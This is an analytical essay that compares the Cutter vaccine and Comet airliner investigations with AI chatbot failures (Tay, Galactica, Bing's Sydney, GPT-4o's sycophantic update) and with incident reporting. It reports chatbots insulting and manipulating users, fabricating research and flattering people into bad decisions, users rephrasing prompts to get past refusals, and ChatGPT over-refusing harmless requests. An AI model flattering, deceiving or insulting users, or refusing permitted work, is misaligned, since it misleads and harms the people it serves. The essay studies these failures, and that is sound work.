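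### Why the trial missed the fault

The children in the 1954 trial had not received Cutter's vaccine. Cutter and two other companies had made batches that passed the safety tests, but the foundation used only vaccine from Parke Davis and Eli Lilly to reduce variation between manufacturers. This was a sensible way to test whether Salk's vaccine worked, but it meant the trial provided no evidence about production at four of the six companies the government licensed a year later.

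The trial's organisers had also checked their vaccine much more carefully. Early in 1954, two of the first six batches tested by the government laboratory failed, and two more failed their makers' tests, which indicated live virus. William Workman, who ran the laboratory, wanted to postpone the trial. Brandt quotes his warning that an occasional batch that passed "may actually contain living virus and be unsafe for use". The government had no legal power to delay the trial, but the foundation agreed to a compromise. A company had to make eleven safe batches in a row before anyone could use its vaccine, and the maker's, Salk's and the government's laboratories each tested every batch.

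These precautions largely disappeared after licensing. The Public Health Service released most batches after reading the manufacturers' written records. Before release, its laboratory had tested only about half of the batches for live virus in cell cultures, and had completed monkey tests on only six. The records described only the batches that a company wanted to sell, so the Service could not tell from them whether the company had thrown away contaminated batches, which were the best sign that its process was unreliable.

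Testing a small sample of a large vaccine batch could not make up for an unreliable process for killing the virus. If one dose in a thousand contains live virus, a test of 100 doses will miss it about 90% of the time, but a batch of 100,000 will contain about a hundred dangerous doses. Treanor (2006) writes in *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's book on the affair, that the makers did not completely understand the killing process. Several had found live virus after the treatment should have finished, but nobody had pooled their experience.

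A good trial can show that a vaccine works when companies make it properly, but somebody still has to check that they keep doing so. Chatbot updates raise a similar problem, because tests of one version may not reveal a fault that its maker introduces in the next.

### New rules and the cost of stopping

On 7 May the Surgeon General recommended suspending all polio vaccination. Representatives of all six companies had just met government advisers and, for the first time, provided data on discarded batches. Inspectors then visited the factories, and the service began clearing vaccine again on 13 May, one manufacturer at a time.

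By the end of May all six companies had accepted stricter requirements to take samples more consistently and test for live virus at two critical points in production, including after filling the final containers. The service also decided to turn its requirements, which had been only guides, into binding regulations. It placed a scientist in each company's factory and set up a larger division to oversee vaccines and similar products. According to *Disease Detectives*, manufacturers seeking a licence now also had to provide a full production history and show consistent safety results.

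The suspension itself did some harm. By late August only 6.5 million children had received the vaccine, instead of the planned 20 million, partly because the new tests slowed production. In early figures from upstate New York, which Langmuir and colleagues included in their report, about 4 in 100,000 vaccinated children aged six to ten developed paralytic polio that season, compared with about 21 in 100,000 unvaccinated children. The children were not randomly assigned to get the vaccine, so some of the difference may have had other causes. If the vaccine accounted for all of it, about 170 more children became paralysed for every million who went without, roughly as many as in the whole Cutter incident. Suspending vaccination was still right while nobody knew which vaccine was safe, but the harm from delay is a strong reason to restart as soon as the evidence allows, as the service did by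 clearing each company separately.

### The Comet

British manufacturer de Havilland's Comet, the world's first jet airliner, began carrying passengers for the airline BOAC in May 1952. It flew much higher than most propeller airliners, so its cabin had to withstand a greater difference in pressure between the air inside and outside. The metal skin stretched slightly as the aircraft climbed and relaxed as it came down. Repeated stretching can cause metal fatigue, in which small cracks grow until the metal breaks under a load it has carried many times before.

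On 10 January 1954, a Comet flying from Rome to London broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped flying its Comets. Investigators had little wreckage to examine, and a committee listed possible causes, with fire among the most likely. Engineers made dozens of changes to address the listed causes, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. BOAC grounded its fleet again, and the government withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

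The changes had not dealt with the real cause, because nobody had found it. The aircraft had been on the ground for ten weeks, so the lack of crashes in that time was no evidence that they were safe to fly. The officials took every suspected cause seriously, but they had no way to test whether the repairs had worked.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aviation research centre at Farnborough, then led a much larger investigation. The Royal Navy recovered much of the Elba aircraft from the seabed. Meanwhile, engineers put the cabin of another BOAC Comet inside a tank built for the test, with its wings sticking out through the sides. They filled the tank and the cabin with water, then repeatedly pumped more into the cabin and let the pressure fall, while hydraulic jacks bent the wings. This reproduced the stresses of a flight in minutes. They used water because it hardly compresses,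 whereas a cabin full of compressed air would have exploded when it failed and destroyed the evidence.

The aircraft had made 1,221 pressurised flights before it went into the tank. After another 1,836 simulated flights, the cabin split open from a crack near the corner of an opening in its side. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft only 900, but apparently identical pieces of metal can take very different times to break from fatigue.

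The tank test showed that fatigue could destroy a Comet much earlier than de Havilland had expected, but it did not prove that fatigue had caused the Elba crash. For that, the investigators relied on the wreckage, which included part of the cabin roof with signs of a fatigue crack near an opening for radio aerials. A public inquiry under Lord Cohen, a senior judge, heard the evidence in October and November 1954 and concluded that fatigue had caused the Elba crash. It said only that the same explanation appeared to fit the crash near Naples, where the wreck lay too deep to recover.

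The inquiry heard that De Havilland's fatigue tests of the cabin had been misleading. A test section had survived more than 16,000 cycles of pressure, far more than the Comet would need. But engineers had earlier checked the strength of the same section by raising the pressure to about twice the normal level, which had permanently stretched the metal around the openings and made it more resistant to fatigue. The aircraft that carried passengers had not had this treatment. As with the polio vaccine, the reassuring result came from testing something different from what the public received.

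Other manufacturers could read the inquiry's findings and apply them to their own aircraft. They learned that stresses around openings in the cabin could be much higher than calculations suggested, and that a fatigue test needed a full-size cabin that had not been overloaded beforehand. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, later said that people from Boeing and Douglas had told him it would have happened to them if it had not happened to the Comet first. He had his company's reputation to defend, but the problem was new to every maker of high-flying jets.

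De Havilland gained less from the findings. Its redesigned Comet 4 entered service in October 1958, the same month as Boeing's larger 707, and the company and its successor built only 114 Comets of all versions. Sharing the findings made flying safer, but it also helped competitors avoid the mistake that had lost de Havilland its lead. A company that expects this may not want to publish what it learns unless someone requires it to.

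### Who investigates

Traceability mattered most in the Cutter case. Investigators could not tell a contaminated dose from a safe one by looking at it, so they needed to know who had made the vaccine and which batch it came from. In the Comet case, everyone already knew which aircraft had crashed, and the difficult part was finding the cause. Because the Comet was grounded, investigators could take months to find it without risking more passengers, and the government could spend heavily on the work.

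In both cases the authorities could stop the product's use quickly, partly because the companies cooperated. The Surgeon General had asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and BOAC had stopped its own flights after the Elba crash. Restarting safely was harder. The Public Health Service let vaccination resume after inspecting factories and reviewing the failures that companies had kept to themselves. The Comet returned to service in March 1954 after repairs aimed at possible causes of the crash, and the passengers and crew of the second aircraft died as a result.

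Independent investigators are valuable partly because a regulator may have contributed to the failure. The Public Health Service investigated the Cutter disaster, which its own checks had failed to prevent. Its final report acknowledged "fundamental weaknesses" in the government's safety tests, but nobody should have to depend on an agency being so frank about itself. In the Comet case, neither de Havilland nor BOAC controlled the investigation at Farnborough, and a judge heard the results in public.

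Aviation later made this separation more formal. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but doesn't write or enforce the rules for airlines. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in a 1974 law, so that it could criticise the department and its aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NTSB can only recommend changes, and the FAA may reject them, but the recommendations are public. Under international rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Courts and regulators can still punish people through separate proceedings.

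### Reports of near misses

People can learn from a crash investigation only after a crash. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a ridge while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The magazine Flying traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to a fatal accident that exposed this lack of shared information.

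The system collects reports of hazards, including near misses, which are failures that could have caused harm but did not. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators can submit reports, and NASA says it has received more than two million since 1976. The reports complement accident investigations by describing what NASA (2017) calls "precursors to the most severe events".

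The FAA can fine people or suspend their licences, which gives them a reason not to report their own mistakes to it. NASA has no such power, so it receives the reports instead. The FAA pays for most of the system, while NASA pays for its director, an arrangement that NASA (2016) says protects its independence and the confidentiality of reports. At least two analysts read each report to identify the hazard, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. They remove details that could identify the sender before NASA shares the information. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA can alert the people who can fix it.

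Someone who reports promptly may also avoid a penalty for breaking a rule. The FAA can still find that the person broke it, but will not fine them or suspend their licence if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. NASA (2021) adds that the person must send the report within 10 days, and that the FAA must not have found another violation by them in the previous five years. This protection encourages people to admit honest mistakes without excusing repeated or deliberate ones. People also report for other reasons, since AOPA says about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules.

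NASA and the US Department of Veterans Affairs have adapted the system for hospitals. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* says software can help process the reports, but human analysts are still essential. A report may describe a mistake in detail without explaining why it was easy to make, and a person who knows the work is more likely than software to notice the omission.

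Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how often accidents or mistakes happen. Suppose pilots make 1,000 mistakes of a certain kind in one year and report a tenth of them, then make 800 the next year and report a quarter. The number of reports doubles from 100 to 200, even though pilots made fewer mistakes. Several people may also report the same event, and people may be more likely to report when they fear the FAA has noticed a violation.

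Calculating a rate also requires the total number of flights on which the mistake could have happened, which the voluntary reports do not include. The NTSB can calculate accident rates because operators must report accidents and the FAA estimates how much flying takes place. AI incident databases modelled on aviation's voluntary reports have the same difficulty with rates as those reports do. But fixing a particular hazard may not require a rate. If one pilot explains clearly why two runway signs are easy to confuse, somebody can inspect the signs.

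## Tay, Galactica and Bing Chat

Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist abuse on Twitter in March 2016. Meta's science-writing model Galactica made up research in November 2022, and in February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat insulted some of its testers and told one that it loved him. The companies took Tay and Galactica offline within days and sharply restricted Bing Chat. No outside body had the power to examine these systems and publish why they failed, as the Farnborough engineers had done with the Comet, so what anyone learned depended mostly on what the companies looked into and chose to disclose.

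### Tay and its Chinese predecessor

Microsoft had good reason to think people would like Tay. It had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014, and about 40 million people were using it two years later. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that people turned to XiaoIce after losing a job or having their hearts broken, and often told it they loved it. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), head of research Peter Lee wrote that this success made his team wonder whether such a chatbot would be as captivating in a very different culture. Tay, designed for Americans aged 18 to 24, was Microsoft's first attempt to find out.

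Microsoft wanted to know whether people would enjoy Tay, and much of its preparation had the same focus. The team built filters, ran studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested the chatbot, in Lee's words, "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". It then put Tay on Twitter, expecting the chatbot to improve through contact with many more people. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016) quotes the claim on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

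Tay was soon using racial slurs and calling feminism a cancer, and Microsoft took it offline in less than 24 hours (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). Lee apologized two days after the launch and blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who had exploited a vulnerability. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight" about this one.

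Microsoft had learned little about this danger from XiaoIce. Motherboard criticised Lee for citing it, because XiaoIce had never faced such abuse and Twitter was full of it. Even a trial with forty million users gives results that hold only for similar people in a similar setting. Chinese platforms also censor political speech heavily, which may have discouraged people from trying to make XiaoIce offensive. De Havilland had made a similar mistake when it trusted a test cabin that was stronger than the ones that flew.

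Lee did not explain the vulnerability, and at least three faults would fit his description. Tay might have learned abusive language from its conversations, as the promise on its website suggests. It might have repeated text that users fed to it. Or it might have composed offensive sentences that better filters would have caught. Each fault would need a different repair, but a company building another chatbot could learn from Lee's post only that strangers on Twitter will try to corrupt it. Microsoft may have kept quiet so that nobody could use the same trick elsewhere. That is a sensible reason to wait a few weeks, but a weaker one once the chatbot is offline and the company has had time to fix the fault.

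It is also hard to tell what Microsoft itself learned. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, said it had needed to solve these problems to avoid making similar mistakes again. He said this in February 2023, the month Bing Chat began insulting people. A spokesperson also said past lessons had helped establish Microsoft's AI principles. Both statements may be true, though other companies wrote such principles without a failure like Tay.

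### Galactica's three days online

Meta trained Galactica on 48 million scientific papers, among other data. According to VentureBeat (2023), it promoted the model for summarising research, solving mathematical problems and writing encyclopedia articles and scientific code. The website described a model that could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge", as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica* reported. Within hours of the launch, scientists were posting its false and biased answers on social media, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022). Matsakis mentions that Galactica made up a study of the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, after three days.

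Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, worried that Galactica would produce papers that looked authoritative but were badly wrong. Any reader would spot the problem in the crushed glass example, but a believable paper with one invented drug dose would be much harder to catch. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that the long-predicted misuse of language models had largely not happened. That was a reasonable point about the past, but far fewer people had used language models by then. When the demo closed, he complained that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it."

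In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2022) praised the research but would have preferred Meta to assess the model more fully before releasing the demo, perhaps through trials with limited access. He also thought distrust of Meta explained part of the reaction, since Stability AI had released its image generator with few safeguards and met little criticism.

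The team knew that Galactica would hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. Ross Taylor, the first author of the Galactica paper, gave his account a year later in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reposted. The demo carried four warnings about hallucination, so Meta learned nothing new when it happened. The team hoped to find out which questions scientists would ask a language model, so that it could use them in later training. A public trial was a good way to do this, but the users included journalists who asked about things outside science, and their questions were of little use for training.

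Taylor blamed overwork for much of what went wrong. His team had eight people, by his estimate about a tenth the size of other teams building large models, and it launched a base model "without checks". Three months earlier, Meta had released BlenderBot 3 with filters and paid reviewers, so some people at the company knew how to run a more careful trial.

Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica had been a research project with a low-key release, and that people had expected far more than the research could deliver. The website's promises surely contributed to those expectations. A cartoon on Janelle Shane's blog AI Weirdness makes this point. A company invites people to try its sophisticated stair-climbing robot, which turns out to be a cardboard box that slides down the stairs, and then asks what anyone expected from cardboard. Pineau also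 said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. That may be true, but a false statement can do more damage in a scientific paper than in a poem.

She mostly described lessons about how to release a model, such as publishing a guide to responsible use. Meta's next major model, Llama, came out in February 2023, and researchers had to fill in a form to get it. LeCun said this was because people had thrown "vitriol" at Meta over Galactica. A week later, someone posted a link to Llama's files on the message board 4chan.

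Meta had also left Galactica's files public, and Shane tested a version of the model after the demo had gone. Closing the website therefore protected casual visitors, which Pineau said was Meta's aim, but did nothing to stop anyone who planned to mass-produce fake papers.

### Why ChatGPT stayed online

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two weeks after Meta took down the Galactica demo. ChatGPT also made confident false statements, but OpenAI kept it online, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. If Pineau is right, people forgave ChatGPT because they expected less of it. But the two releases also differed in several ways besides presentation.

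| | Galactica | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Meta, which many people already distrusted | OpenAI, a much smaller and less familiar company |
| Advertised use | Scientific work | General conversation |
| Training after the base model | Released as a base model | Further training on people's judgements of its answers |
| Warnings about false answers | Four on the demo itself | A clear statement in the launch announcement |
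| Early users | Many scientists and journalists | More than a million people within days |
| Maker's response | Closed the demo | Patched some answers and carried on |

What the companies promised probably did more than their warnings to shape how people received Galactica and ChatGPT, since both companies gave warnings. Invented references in a literature review are worse than useless to a scientist, but someone who asks for a limerick doesn't mind if it is untrue. ChatGPT's extra training also made it better at following instructions, which gave people more reason to tolerate its mistakes. Pineau's explanation is also convenient for Meta, since it puts more of the blame on the public's expectations than on the model.

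Researchers could easily test the effect of presentation by giving the same model to two randomly chosen groups. They would tell one group that it was a scientific assistant and the other that it was an experimental chatbot, then ask both to rate the same wrong answers. Without such a comparison, the history of the two products shows only that a model with this fault could stay available to the public, and that ChatGPT's makers had much longer than Galactica's to learn from users.

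It doesn't show that ChatGPT did less harm, because a model that is wrong half as often but answers a thousand times as many questions gives five hundred times as many wrong answers.

### Bing Chat and its long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, and began admitting testers from a waiting list. The chatbot complained to the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien about news coverage of its mistakes. NPR reported that it then called him short, ugly and overweight and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. It told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that its name was Sydney (an old internal code name), that it loved him and that he didn't really love his wife. The Jakarta Post's *Users say Microsoft's Bing chatbot gets defensive and testy* (2023) reported that other users posted screenshots in which it insisted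 that the year was 2022 or told someone who doubted its accuracy that they had "not been a good user".

Microsoft had done a good deal of testing before the launch. Its paper *The new Bing* (2023) describes red teaming with OpenAI from late summer 2022, followed by many rounds of attacks on the Bing chatbot itself. It mentions measuring harmful content, claims that search results did not support, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. The chatbot's declaration of love to a journalist does not quite fit any of these categories.

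OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing and said that odd or inaccurate answers would be hard to reduce, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Business Today's *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (2023). Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, told NPR that the company had "absolutely" expected to find a handful of cases where things did not work properly. Almost any outcome would have fitted that expectation. He also said that there were a handful of bad conversations among a million testers, but that count can include only the conversations that somebody reported.

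Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the chatbot's first week, traced the problem to conversations of 15 or more questions. Microsoft thought that very long conversations confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The post also reported that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. That figure may be accurate, but it doesn't rule out vile responses to a few users.

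Microsoft then limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. The post that introduced the limits, also called *The new Bing & Edge*, said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Many testers asked for longer conversations, and the company soon raised the limits to six and 60. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing and Edge* that internal testing would not typically find such "long and intricate" sessions, and that it had tested in the open in order to find them. Scott went further and told Roose that these things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

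Microsoft's figure makes Scott's claim hard to believe. If one conversation in a hundred reaches 50 messages, 300 conversations chosen at random have about a 95% chance of including at least one that long. Conversations of 15 questions, or about 30 messages, must have been at least as common. Employees may talk to a chatbot differently from strangers, and most long conversations may have gone well. Even so, Microsoft could have paid fifty people to chat with it for two hours each and be deliberately difficult.

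Microsoft's explanation may well have been correct, but the limits were a poor test of it. The company shortened conversations at about the time Bing began refusing to discuss its feelings or the name Sydney. If the outbursts then became rarer, either change could have been the cause. Randomly assigning testers different limits, with everything else the same, would have shown how much conversation length mattered.

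By April Microsoft was calling the problem "conversational drift" and was still looking for other ways to reduce it. According to Business Today, Microsoft needed several months before Bing could hold long conversations without outbursts. In May the company opened Bing to more people, and Microsoft (2023) called learning from the preview "critical to our success".

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told NPR that a company trying to anticipate every kind of conversation might take so long that a competitor would release its product first. He still thought Microsoft had released the chatbot irresponsibly, given how many people it would talk to.

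### The complaints from India

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT appeared, a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen and told Gupta, "you are irrelevant and doomed". The support agent didn't seem to know what Gupta was talking about. Another user wrote that the chatbot needed to be "removed or fixed completely", as Matsakis reported.

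Few people noticed the thread until Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data-mapping company Nomic, drew attention to it in February 2023. Mollman could not independently confirm that Sydney had written the replies. The date is good evidence that it had, though, because whoever posted them described Sydney's name and manner more than two months before the launch. According to Willison's *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023), Microsoft later took down the forum, and only an archived copy of the thread survives.

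Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, at first insisted that nobody had complained during a year of trials in several markets. According to Matsakis, he later conceded that his team seemed to have overlooked some reports. A spokesperson said Microsoft had been testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India since late 2020, and that the results had informed the new Bing. If testers had complained only about much older models, Microsoft might reasonably have expected the new one to behave differently.

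In a 2024 New York Times article, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, said he had been told that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees believed the new version contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the tests through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop the wider launch. Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw denied this, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

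Microsoft reversed that denial in April 2026, after the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI. The company confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the episode had been "kind of completely ignored".

Users in India probably saw behaviour much like Bing Chat's before the launch, and at least some people at the two companies probably heard about it. Nobody has shown publicly that Gupta was talking to GPT-4, or how many others complained. Parakhin may have been sincere, since reports can reach a safety board without reaching the executive who runs the product, much as United Airlines' warning about the approach to Dulles never reached TWA.

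This history suggests that Microsoft didn't need to release Bing Chat to a million people to find the fault, because a smaller trial had apparently found it already. The people exposed to the fault in that trial didn't know they were using an unreleased model. Microsoft could have learned more that winter by reading its own support forum and asking its engineers to reproduce what Gupta described.

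### What crowds find, and what they miss

Users and reporters exposed most of these faults, usually by trying odd questions to see what would happen. Gary Marcus, a scientist and author, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had spent years devising questions to expose the weaknesses of language models. After ChatGPT's release, they wrote in Communications of the ACM that strangers on the internet were running tests that were often more creative than theirs and covered far more subjects. In three years of thinking about simple arithmetic, it had not occurred to either of them to check whether a model could count.

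Public tests could also lead to quick fixes. Users showed that ChatGPT would judge who was a good scientist by race and sex, and OpenAI soon made it answer such requests with a mostly standard refusal. But people got around the refusal by rephrasing the question, and ChatGPT also began refusing harmless requests. A popular Twitter thread then wrongly claimed that OpenAI had fixed such problems.

Marcus and Davis also saw weaknesses in this kind of testing. The reports were scattered across social media, the same question could get a different answer each time, and outside scientists could not see whatever OpenAI was collecting. Marcus and Davis set up a public collection in which each entry had to name the model, describe the error and include the text or a screenshot. They left out correct answers because another website already collected examples of every kind.

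As with pilots' voluntary reports, nobody can calculate a failure rate from such a collection. Suppose a model gets a certain question wrong 2% of the time, and a thousand people ask it, hoping for a funny mistake. About twenty will get one and may post it, while the other 980 will have nothing worth posting. Anyone who sees only the twenty screenshots could easily conclude that the model nearly always fails.

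In *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, Advait Sarkar (2025) of the University of Cambridge discusses three famous AI mistakes: advice to glue cheese to pizza, advice to eat a small rock every day, and the claim that "strawberry" has two Rs. Sarkar doubts that many of the questions behind such mistakes are tests, because the people who repeat them already know the answers. They want something funny to share, and good advice would disappoint them. Sarkar therefore calls the stupid answers "correct", because they give people what they wanted. In Harry Collins's terms, these people are putting on a demonstration instead of running an experiment.

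Sarkar thinks the jokes are unlikely to distract the public from more serious questions about AI, since plenty of people discuss those questions too. He grants that someone might dismiss worries about jobs because AI can't even spell "strawberry". His main complaint is that when researchers fill papers and talks with silly answers, they have less room for examples of real harm, and the examples they do include look less serious. He wants them to stop using such answers as evidence of failure and to rely on more systematic methods, such as red teaming.

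Researchers should take that advice when they want to know how common or how harmful a fault is. But Sarkar goes too far in calling it simply wrong to treat stupid answers as failures. The pizza advice came from an old joke on Reddit and the rock advice from a satirical article in The Onion. The people who asked may only have wanted a laugh, but they showed that the system could present a joke as information. Sarkar accepts that a less obvious absurdity could mislead someone who wanted a real answer, and leaves such cases for later work. A researcher could start by planting satire among the sources for a hundred ordinary health questions and counting how often the system repeats it as advice.

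## GPT-4o's flattering update and Grok's repeated failures

Outsiders still don't know how users got past Tay's filters, or how many testers in India complained about Sydney. OpenAI disclosed much more about the GPT-4o update that it released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because the model flattered people too heavily. Elon Musk's company xAI mostly gave short explanations for the several public failures of its chatbot Grok in 2025 and early 2026.

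### How OpenAI trained the model to flatter

Willison (2025) reported that the new GPT-4o told a Reddit user that a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" was genius and deserved a $30,000 investment. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, newer data and memory (what ChatGPT retains from a person's earlier conversations). One change added another reward signal (a score used in training), based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

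Giving users' ratings more weight can make a model more flattering even if the main signal doesn't change. Suppose someone asks about a hopeless business plan. On the main signal, an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 6, while on users' ratings the honest answer scores 5 and the flattering one 9. If users' ratings make up a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training will make flattery more common. The two answers tie when users' ratings make up a third of the total.

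The same arithmetic may explain how each change could look beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Three changes that each moved 15% of the weight towards pleasing the user would do no visible harm separately, but together they would make the flattering answer score higher. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal to see whether the flattery stopped. It also had evidence that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though not in general.

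### Four checks and a launch

OpenAI checked the finished update in four main ways before releasing it.

| Check | What OpenAI saw | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good results, including on behaviour | None of the tests used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off | They worried more about tone and style, and managers trusted the numbers more |
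| Safety tests | Nothing that stopped the launch | They looked mostly for help that the model might give a malicious user |
| A/B test | The users who tried the new version seemed to like it | Ratings and usage can improve when a model flatters people |

OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings to help judge the result, so a model that had learned to please people at the expense of the truth would do well on the A/B test. The test may still have been a good comparison of what users liked, but including ten times as many users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

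According to a summary of a New York Times investigation by The Decoder, a technology news site, one candidate, known inside OpenAI as HH, won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. Daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published before the post-mortem, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But people may keep returning to a chatbot because it flatters them, so measuring their satisfaction for longer would not necessarily expose the problem.

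A better test would have compared the model's answers with each other, which doesn't require knowing how users felt about them. OpenAI could have submitted the same weak essay twice, once as a user who was proud of it and once as a user who hated it, and checked whether the model's assessment changed.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. So OpenAI learned more from the failure about how it made decisions than about language models. It had no launch test for a known risk, and it had a warning from experienced people that it could not quantify.

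Accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Times reported that the team responsible for the model's tone did call HH too sycophantic, and that managers approved it anyway. Both could be true if the testers and the team were different people, but then OpenAI left out the most important warning. Either way, the company admitted that it had put good numbers ahead of its experts' unease and that this was "the wrong call".

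### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It then monitored early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This reduced the worst of the behaviour while they prepared the rollback, which began on Monday 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

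OpenAI did not say why the public objected so quickly to a model that the trial users had liked, but two explanations seem plausible. Someone in an A/B test sees only their own conversations and may enjoy being called a genius, whereas after the launch people could compare screenshots and see ChatGPT giving many other users the same praise. Or most users may have gone on liking the model, and the complaints came from a minority whose examples spread widely on social media.

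*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 analysis of online discussions, provides some evidence for both reactions. About 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, while about 1.3% described a loss of trust. One user had been "deeply convinced" that a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept praising it. The percentages cover only what people chose to post, so they don't show how many users benefited or suffered.

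The rollback restored the March version, which The Decoder says also had sycophancy problems. Altman had already started receiving emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nothing had before. The Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

One of the dead was a teenager, Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the flattering update, so the update cannot have contributed. We can't tell from the Times's cases how often ChatGPT causes or worsens a crisis, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway. But if even a few of the allegations are true, the version OpenAI treated as safe to restore was already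 dangerous for some people.

### What OpenAI changed

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its other tests, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

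Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University told Fortune (2025) that fully dealing with sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5, which it launched in August 2025, by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report OpenAI published with the model, reports that GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy on a fixed set of test conversations and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In a random sample of answers to real users in early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users.

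The test score is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do well on a score for the same fault. The figures from real conversations are stronger, since OpenAI had not picked conversations in which it expected an improvement, but they still depend on the company's own way of recognising sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review on LessWrong, accepts that removing blatant flattery is a large improvement, but raises the worry that training against it will eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. Wentworth saw the same problem in training for approval.

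OpenAI kept some of its other promises. In April 2025, it had not used research on emotional reliance in its launch decisions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that by October the company had created tests for emotional reliance and consulted more than 170 mental health experts. It also reports 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of OpenAI's standards in sensitive conversations. OpenAI had released the flattering update without an announcement because it expected the changes to be subtle. In August 2026, it published a safety report, *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, for an update to an existing model. The report included mental health tests and, for the first time, tests designed for teenage users.

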